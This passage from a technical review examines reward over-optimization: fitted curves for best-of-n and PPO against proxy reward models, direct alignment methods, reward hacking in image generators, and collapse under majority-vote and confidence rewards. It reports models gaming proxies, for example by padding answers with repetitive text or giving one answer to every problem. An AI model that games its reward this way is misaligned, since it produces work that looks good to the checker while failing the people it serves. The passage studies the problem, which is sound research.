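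They optimized language models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters against these proxies. Best-of-n ran up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the model moves in each update. They shifted all scores so that the unoptimized model averaged zero, so a negative gold reward is worse than that model's average.

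With both optimizers, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

### Two formulas and their turning points

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. R is the gold reward, and a and b are constants that they fitted to the data:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the distance a/(2b) as the maximum score.) The gold reward returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

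The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b − b·ln d. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). The distance at this zero is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

These ratios don't depend on a or b. Let x be the distance as a multiple of the peak's distance, and measure the gold reward as a share of its peak value. Every best-of-n curve then becomes x(2 − x), and every reinforcement-learning curve becomes x(1 − ln x):

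| KL divergence as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

Best-of-n seems to lose its gains sooner, but its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Under the formula, if the gold reward peaks at n = 10, it returns to zero at about n = 740. For a peak at n = 100, it returns to zero at about n = 5 million, and for a peak at n = 1,000, at about n = 50 billion. Except with the poorest proxies, a developer who uses best-of-n might see the gold reward fall from its peak but would not reach the point where it falls below its starting value.

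The two formulas are also closely related. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried d(a − b·d^γ), and the best fits had a small exponent γ. This expression is the best-of-n formula when γ = 1, and it becomes the logarithmic formula as γ approaches zero, with a and b redefined. It returns to zero at (1 + γ)^(1/γ) times the distance of its peak, a factor that is 2 when γ = 1 and approaches e as γ approaches zero. The researchers chose the logarithmic formula because it has one fewer constant.

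If b is above zero, a fitted curve of this kind must eventually peak, fall below zero and keep falling without limit, even if the run behind it stopped before its peak. Best-of-n can't follow such a curve forever if the gold reward is bounded, because the gold reward then settles at the average for the very highest-scoring answers. The reinforcement-learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, where the researchers say it probably fails.

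Within the measured range, though, the best-of-n formula accurately predicted results that the researchers had not seen when they chose it. They had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve up to 10 nats, but little evidence about its shape beyond that.

### What changes with the size of the models

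The same two formulas fitted proxies across a thousandfold range of sizes. The researchers left out two even smaller proxies, which were hardly better than chance and didn't follow the trend. So in this setting, the proxy's size didn't affect whether a decline occurred or what shape it took.

The position and height of the peak changed with the proxy's size. For best-of-n, the coefficients a and b both changed smoothly with the logarithm of that size. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant and b fell as proxies grew. The reinforcement learning peak occurs where the square root of the KL divergence equals e^(a/b − 1), so a modest change in b moves it a long way. For example, with invented constants, if a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

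More training data for the proxy had a similar effect, although the constants followed a less regular trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimization. Making four passes through the same comparisons instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass through four times as many raised it substantially. The researchers suspected that any two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If so, a reward model's size matters only because it affects how well the model predicts the judge.

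The size of the optimized language model made much less difference. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger model might exploit the proxy sooner. The result held with both a small and a large proxy.

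Two sizes are limited evidence, however. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collects published findings on how safety problems change with model size and notes that most comparisons cover two to five sizes within one family. The language models, proxies and gold model in this experiment all shared the GPT-3 design, so it can't show whether the result holds for other architectures.

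### Why the gold reward falls

Normally distributed error independent of the goal would lower the gains without reversing them, so Gao and colleagues looked for another cause. They think most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. The proxy could then score longer answers higher without limit, and an optimizer would lengthen answers past the point where it helps. The researchers report that in other experiments on the same kind of prompts, optimized models did write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

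They attribute the constant b mainly to this effect, and use the constant a to measure ordinary selection for noise. On this reading, b falls as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models judge unfamiliar answers better. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by separating familiar answers from unfamiliar ones.

One of their examples also shows the limits of a synthetic goal. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water, and used a proxy with 12 million parameters to pick the best of n answers. At n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

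A single riddle proves little about the averages, but it shows that the gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment. The curves therefore measure how far one reward model's scores diverge from another's. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out further over-optimization caused by the mismatch between the labels and what people want. People might notice the decline before the gold model's scores fall, especially if the two reward models share mistakes.

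### The choice of axis

The gold reward rose and fell much more slowly with KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the initial model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

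Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. A model that learned to write "large" instead of "big" would diverge from its initial behaviour, but its proxy and gold rewards might not change. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence can be used to measure optimization pressure for any one optimizer, but not to compare optimizers.

When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two optimizers looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but later reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward. So whether the optimizer affects where the peak occurs depends partly on how optimization is measured. The proxy score is the more natural measure for Sohl-Dickstein's claim, which is about what happens when the proxy improves too much. It is less convenient for comparing different proxies, because their scores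 may use different scales.

The likeness is approximate. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d with both optimizers, so the change of axis mostly stretches or compresses each curve without altering its formula. But the two rescaled formulas differ by less than 15% of the peak's height between 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak's distance, so they would be hard to tell apart on a plot of that region.

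### KL penalties and fresh proxies

During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty reduces the proxy score by a multiple of the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence and stopped at different points on it.

The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, much as the ridge penalty does in regression. A strong enough penalty prevents the decline by keeping the model from passing the peak, but a developer can't determine the required strength from the proxy alone. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also observed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

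Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the proxy. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, with a and b unchanged. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), so the total is d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k). The peak is k times as far away and k times as high as with a single round. The researchers derived this formula but didn't test it. It can't hold for very large k, because the gain at any fixed distance would grow without limit.

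### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train a language model on pairs of answers without first building a reward model. They rely on the fact that, in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, the model that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability p proportional to q·e^(r/β). Here q is the answer's initial probability and r is its reward. Solving for r gives β·ln(p/q) plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Any language model therefore implies a reward for each answer, and developers can train it until the implied rewards match people's preferences.

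Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three versions of this idea. Let m be the implied reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

| Method | Loss on each pair | Effect of raising m past 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Loss keeps falling |
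| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | (m − 1)² | Loss rises |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | Loss stays at zero |

They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. For each method and size, they used seven values of β, which controls how far the model can move from its starting point; a smaller β lets it move further. They used the win rate as the goal, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

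With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak constraints did best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest. The decline therefore began before the models had seen any example twice, unlike when language models overfit on repeated text.

Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and began to get worse almost at once. The larger model was less prone to decline, and when trained with IPO it showed little or no decline within the range of the experiment. This may be because IPO's loss penalizes a model for separating the two answers too far.

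This result need not conflict with the earlier finding that the size of the language model hardly moves the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the language model and the proxy were separate networks. In direct alignment, one network serves as both, so a larger language model also means a better proxy. The result fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies cause less over-optimization.

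Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that size matters because weaker models rely more on simple features. Summary length explained more of the variation in implied reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones. Correcting for length in the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Preference pairs also leave much of the model's behaviour unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely before training, and the data contain only two judgments, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. The model can achieve this by giving each of them a probability of one half, or by giving nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest evenly between the first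 two.

In a small test with a recurrent network and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. Some movement of this kind seems useful. In the summarization experiments, the win rate first rose as the preferred summaries in the data became less likely, and fell only after they had become even less likely.

Developers would struggle to notice the decline from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

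The win rates agree with both the reinforcement learning formula and the best-of-n formula, so they don't establish the shape of the curve. The reinforcement learning formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because a win rate can't fall below zero.

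The researchers saw similar declines when they used DPO and SLiC to train Gemma2-2b, a model from another family, on conversations. This is some evidence that whether a decline occurs doesn't depend on the model family, although they did not repeat the size comparison with Gemma.

### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude that the best achievable gain in gold reward over the initial model grows roughly like the square root of min(ln M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

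They model the gold rewards of different answers as independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. K limits the gain because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A model that stays close to its initial behaviour can't concentrate on rare, excellent answers.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a share p of these are suitable for a given prompt, the developer knows something about roughly 2pM of them. The best of that many draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average, so even someone who knew exactly how good each answer was could gain no more. When K is larger than ln(2pM), only more comparisons can raise this limit, and allowing more KL divergence doesn't.

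To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model derived from Llama and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and the proxies came from different developers. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

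For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. The experiments therefore establish that returns diminish steeply as data grow, but they give weaker support for the exact formula. Replacing best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning gave nearly the same fits.

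These results don't establish that the gold reward falls after its peak. The scaling law uses only the highest gold reward at each M, which doesn't show what happens at larger n. The appendix plots full best-of-n curves for four amounts of data, but the text doesn't report a decline in them.

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, optimizing the proxy harder can't lower the gold reward. They prove that their law is attainable with a proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. If the optimizer has no other information about the answers, the average gold reward of its choices must equal their average proxy score. Allowing a larger KL divergence can raise the best proxy score or leave it unchanged, so the same is true of the gold reward, which levels off once the comparisons provide no more information. The paper's statement that raising the proxy score eventually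 lowers the gold reward comes from Gao and colleagues' measurements and doesn't follow from its own model.

The argument about this proxy doesn't depend on normal distributions or on any particular goal. Optimizing a proxy that scores unfamiliar answers at their average gold reward does no harm on average, even if the proxy is wrong about every one of them. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, because it is trained to rank the pairs in its data correctly, which leaves its scores elsewhere largely to chance. This is a strong objection to the idea that the choice of proxy doesn't matter. It has limited force in practice, because calculating the expected reward requires knowing how gold rewards are distributed before any comparisons, and developers don't know this for real answers.

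### Image generators tuned on reward models

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used several proxies to tune Janus-Pro, an image generator with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The proxies included HPS, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer; an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the image; and ORM, a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

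As the generator's score on each proxy rose, something that the proxy didn't measure got worse. Training the 1-billion-parameter generator on the detector or on ORM lowered its scores for human preference and visual quality. Training it on HPS made the colours vivid and often oversaturated, and made the generator worse at including the right objects. Every proxy led to images with structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

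They also had GPT-4o rate images before and after training for consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty. The overall score gives these weights of 70%, 20% and 10%:

| Proxy used in training | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.278 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.469 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.379 | 0.516 |

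Training on HPS left the small generator well above its starting score and the large one slightly below its own. The proxy, the measure of the goal and the basic design were the same for both. The large generator started out much better, so the result fits the suggestion in *Constructing Goodhart* that a system has more to lose once it is already good. The result also shows that larger models don't always suffer less, although they did in direct alignment.

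The drop of 0.017 is small, however, and depends on how one defines the goal. The large generator's images became less consistent with their prompts and less realistic, but more beautiful. With equal weights for the three ratings, the overall score would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. The table also compares only two moments, so it can't show whether either generator passed a peak during training.

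The researchers used a small set of human annotations to test HPS. In each of 202 image pairs, annotators had found visible faults in one image and none in the other. HPS scored the faultless image higher in only 108 pairs (53%), barely better than chance. The researchers then built a reward for faultless images from about 200 examples, and it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Optimizing HPS alone had left the large generator's score below its starting point, but adding this reward to HPS raised the score to 0.488, above the starting point.

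The same weakness appears with another kind of optimizer. *DiT-Air* (2025) tuned an image generator by following the gradient of HPS directly, without reinforcement learning, and stopped training early because the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. The tuned generator's images had fewer structural faults and matched the prompt better, so here too moderate optimization helped. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that early stopping only halts training before the collapse and leaves its causes in place.

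That paper defines reward hacking in image generators as a rise in the reward score while people judge the images to be worse. Most of the measurements use a weaker test, with a second model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used gold reward models, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o for the ratings before and after training. Their results show how closely one model's scores track another's during optimization. When both models miss the same fault, as HPS and several other image reward models did with duplicated limbs, this test can miss a decline that people would notice.

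## Rewards computed from a model's own confidence

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can reward a language model for correct answers without a learned reward model. But they still need the correct answer to every training problem, which gets expensive when the problems are hard. Several groups have therefore replaced the correct answers with a proxy from the model itself. In majority voting, the model attempts each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the most common one. Other proxies reward the model for being confident in what it writes.

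*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares five of these proxies. Two use entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one.

| Proxy | Reward for one attempt |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | How far the model's prediction for each token is from treating all tokens as equally likely, averaged over the attempt |
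| Token-level entropy | Minus the entropy of the prediction for each token, averaged over the attempt |
| Trajectory-level entropy | ln of the probability of each token written, averaged over the attempt |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens written |

The goal is still to answer correctly. But whereas a reward model usually stays fixed during training, these proxies change whenever the model does.

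### How each update sharpens the model

He and colleagues call the effect of these rewards "sharpening", meaning that the model gives more and more probability to whatever it already preferred. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal update follows the same formula as in direct alignment, q·e^(r/β), where q is now an answer's probability before the update. Majority voting gives a reward r of 1 to the most common answer and 0 to every other. If the most common answer has probability m, the ideal update therefore multiplies its odds, m/(1 − m), by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way, so this factor is an upper limit.

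Suppose that β = 1, that the most common answer starts at 40% and that the second most common starts at 35%. The odds of the first are 0.67, and each full update multiplies them by about 2.72:

| Full updates | Most common answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.6% |

The calculation never uses the correct answer. Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 99% if the most common answer is right, but falls from 35% to 0.6% if the second answer is right.

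He and colleagues proved that the most common answer's probability approaches 1 if that answer stays the same throughout and every update makes some progress. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition. To check the result, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, with 1,024 attempts per update. On four problems, the most common answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to about 99% within 50 updates.

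But sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would not usually ruin it. Average accuracy would end at the share of problems where the model's most common answer was initially correct. If that share is 60% and every problem has the probabilities in the example, accuracy rises from 38% to 60% and never falls. If the share is only 20%, accuracy falls from 36% to 20% without rising first. Accuracy would collapse to almost zero only if the most common answer was initially wrong on nearly every problem, or if some other mechanism was involved.

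The derivation also restarts from the current model at every update, whereas a KL penalty usually measures divergence from the initial model. With that usual penalty, the odds could never exceed e^(1/β) times their initial value, and with β = 1 training would stop at 64%. He et al. used no KL penalty in their default runs. When they added one, they set β to 0.005, which would let the odds grow by a factor of e^200. As such a loose limit would suggest, the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates.

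### Why training on wrong votes can help

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 500 problems in MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening each problem separately could not have produced this gain, because it would have left the majority answers unchanged. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that such gains come from training on other problems, since a model uses the same weights for every problem and each update combines the signals from a whole batch. They estimate that a problem's own signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the combined update pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

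Errors unrelated to each other therefore mostly cancel. Suppose each reward of 0 or 1 is flipped at random with probability ε. A flipped reward pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the average update is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε times the correct one. With 20% of rewards flipped, the model learns in the same direction at 60% of the speed. This training result parallels the one for best-of-n, where independent errors can't push the goal below its starting value.

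Errors that follow a common rule add up instead. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the average update under various rewards and the average update under correct answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means their directions are partly opposite.

| Reward | Share of attempts wrongly rewarded | Cosine with the correct update |
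|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct answers, flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct answers, flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |
| Length of the attempt | Not applicable | −0.415 |

(The estimate can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error.) Flips by length withhold the reward from the longest correct attempts and give it to the shortest incorrect ones. At the same error rate, random flips preserved the direction of the update, while flips by length nearly destroyed it. Two proxies that are wrong equally often can therefore have opposite effects on the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the proxy doesn't matter.

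Wilson and colleagues also found a cosine close to 1 for majority voting in the four other Qwen and Llama models they examined, before any training. But similar updates did not produce equally good models. Twenty updates raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2% when the rewards came from voting, and to 84.5% when they came from correct answers. The errors in successive updates shared a small component, so they built up slightly faster than random errors would. The training runs were too short to show a collapse.

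### The rise and the fall

Longer runs do collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three competitions. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the competitions fell.

They then varied four settings to see whether better tuning would prevent this:

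- Attempts per problem. With 32 attempts, the model collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With 8 or fewer it was stable for a full pass through the problems.
- Updates per batch of attempts. When the model made a single update after attempting 64 problems, it was at its most stable. When it made a separate update for each of the 64, it collapsed within 20 steps, probably because later updates used rewards that no longer matched the changed model.
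- Randomness in sampling. More random attempts delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
- The KL penalty, which made little difference.

One pass at these settings takes only about 270 updates, so completing it without collapse is weak evidence of stability. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes. Tuning greatly changed when the decline occurred but did not prevent it.

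Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained the model by majority vote on the DAPO problems. Its accuracy on three held-out competitions roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then fell. The majority-vote reward jumped at about the time accuracy began to fall. The collapsed model wrote a string of almost random tokens and then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem.

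A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward under majority voting, because all its attempts agree, and doing so is easier than solving the problems. But the problems have different answers, so the model gets almost all of them wrong, and its accuracy ends far below where it started. This is one of the few cases in which Sohl-Dickstein's stronger prediction, that the goal ends up worse than without any optimization, clearly came true.

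The other proxies failed differently. Performance declined slowly with self-certainty, as it did with majority voting. With probability as the reward, the model wrote extremely short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003, so stopping early raises the reward more than reasoning well does.

The two entropy rewards are averages, so shortening an answer doesn't raise them, but padding it with predictable text does. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the average ln probability is −0.105. Adding 900 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.999 raises the average to −0.011. Models trained on these rewards learned to repeat themselves. The decline occurred under both kinds of reward, but its form depended on the proxy's formula.

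He and colleagues write that training on such rewards "universally follows a rise-then-fall pattern", but results in their appendix make self-certainty a partial exception. With self-certainty as the reward, changing the number of attempts per problem had little effect, and the model neither collapsed nor improved much. These runs were short, however, and a proxy that barely improves the goal is a weak counterexample to the claim that optimizing a proxy further does harm.

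### Why some models last longer

To compare models, He and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of attempts that get the same reward from majority voting as they would from the correct answer. They defined the collapse step as the first update at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. At that point, almost every attempt is wrong but still gets a reward.

He et al. measured the collapse step for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, using settings chosen to make collapse happen quickly. Three models collapsed between updates 14 and 22, and the other four between updates 112 and 195. The models that lasted longer also tended to improve more when trained on correct answers. He et al. suggest that the collapse step measures how well a model's initial confidence matches its correctness, and propose using it to test which models are worth training further, since the test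 needs little compute.

A separate comparison included the training that each model had received beforehand:

| Model | Prior training | Result of majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General text only | Failed by update 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Also fine-tuned on example answers | Improved, then collapsed later |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General text only | Reward accuracy near zero by update 200 |
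| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Also trained on a stronger model's answers | Reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout |

He and colleagues attribute the contrast between Qwen and Llama to architecture, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Both families are transformers with broadly similar designs, and the models in the table also differ in size and training data. Design hardly changes within each family, yet prior training made a large difference. Among the Qwen models, the distilled version and one trained on additional mathematics were stable, while the plain and instruction-tuned versions reached complete self-agreement by update 180. All the Llama models collapsed, the plain one first, followed by the versions trained on mathematics, on example answers and on instructions. Prior training is therefore the better-supported explanation, although no single kind helped consistently. Instruction-tuned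 models were among the first to fail in the Qwen family but the last in the Llama family.

The smaller model remained stable for longer in two comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a mathematics-trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 updates. Two pairs are not much evidence, but they go against Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that much larger models are a remedy.

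Some models improve even when the reward carries almost no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that such rewards helped some model families and not others. Qwen was among those that benefited, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the limits of their own training runs. A random reward pushes the model towards right and wrong answers equally on average, so any gain must come from something else. The reward might bring out abilities the model already had, or the training algorithm might favour certain answers regardless of the reward.

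Later papers questioned the interpretation of these gains. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examines them in terms of entropy and of clipping, the rule that limits how far each update can move the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, the leaking of test problems into a model's training data. If a model has already seen the test answers, even an uninformative reward might help it recall them, and the measured gain would overstate any improvement on new problems. An early rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that a confidence-based proxy tracks the goal, unless the same rise appears in other model families and on new problems.

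### Small sets of problems

The clearest exception to "universally" comes from He and colleagues' own experiments, which varied the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO-17k, for 600 updates each time. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds and report that the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

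With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward came close to its maximum of 1, and performance on the goal still hadn't declined. Training could hardly push the proxy any further, because once all attempts at a problem agree, they all get the same reward and the update doesn't favour any of them. This counts against a reply that a defender of Sohl-Dickstein might make, that the smaller runs did not push the proxy hard enough.

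Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can improve a model's accuracy on new problems even when the majority answers are wrong. In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers was correct, and the model's answers to the same problem agreed more often. Yet its accuracy on two held-out competitions improved.

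This makes majority voting useful for test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it has to solve, without seeing the answers. On 40 competition problems, the model's accuracy rose and then held steady, and its accuracy on a different competition also improved. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on 30 problems. By the end, their model gave the same answer almost every time it attempted a given problem, but it did not give one answer to all the problems.

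He et al. think that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from its initial state, and the one trained on 512 had moved about twice as far. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why more problems should be dangerous, since in ordinary training on a finite sample, more examples reduce the harm.

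### A preference shared by many problems

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model of N problems, each with two possible answers, A and B. For problem i, the logarithm of the odds of answering A is u_i + λv, where u_i is specific to that problem, v is a general preference for A shared by all the problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. With three attempts per problem, majority voting changes these log-odds at an average rate proportional to F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of A. F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more likely answer to each problem becomes even more likely.

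If the model gives A the higher probability on half of the problems and B on the other half, the two halves' effects on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards A, the model becomes slightly more confident on the first half and slightly less confident on the second. As long as the probability of the more likely answer is below about 79% on each problem, greater confidence strengthens a problem's effect on v. The first half then outweighs the second, and v moves further towards A. Above about 79%, greater confidence weakens the effect, so the imbalance shrinks.

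The outcome is a race. Each u_i changes only when its own problem comes up, so the problems become confident at a rate proportional to 1/N. Every problem affects v, so the shared preference grows at a rate that does not depend on N. With more problems, the shared preference has longer to grow before the individual answers settle. The model collapses when N exceeds roughly

2.6/(λ² × ln(0.096/F)),

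where F is the initial rate for the preferred answer, 0.096 is the largest value that F can take, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62%, F is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 problems. Ding's simulations at these values gave 536. Above the threshold, every problem ends with the same answer, and accuracy falls from 80% to the 50% expected by chance. Doubling λ cuts the threshold to about a quarter. If the preferred answers all start above 79%, the simple model never collapses, however many problems there are.

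Ding also tested the idea in a small transformer that reads six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. The plain version collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A modified version also computes the output with the two halves of the input swapped, and subtracts it from the original output. The subtraction cancels any preference that is the same for all inputs, and this version never collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable output bias that restored such a preference, the collapses returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed.

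This comes unusually close to a clean test of architecture. The two versions had the same goal, proxy and underlying network, and whether the model collapsed depended only on how the network produced its output. This contradicts the claim that architecture doesn't matter. However, the modification works because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer, and few real tasks have such a symmetry.

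The theory is less successful at predicting individual cases. For 71% of the settings, Ding correctly predicted from measurements taken before training whether most runs would collapse, no better than always predicting a collapse. One confident network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes part of the error to changes during training in how strongly the problems influence each other. The paper does not test a pre-trained language model, so its account of He and colleagues' threshold is plausible but unconfirmed.

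Adding a reward for using both answers equally often stopped the small transformer from giving one answer to everything. But the network then learned another rule that divided the inputs evenly and had nothing to do with the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### Fixed labels and self-checking

Developers can also prevent the collapse by keeping the proxy fixed during training. Shafayat and colleagues collected the initial model's majority answer to each problem once and trained on those stored answers. The labels contained the same kind of mistakes as before, but training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to ordinary majority voting. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a high reward, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem.

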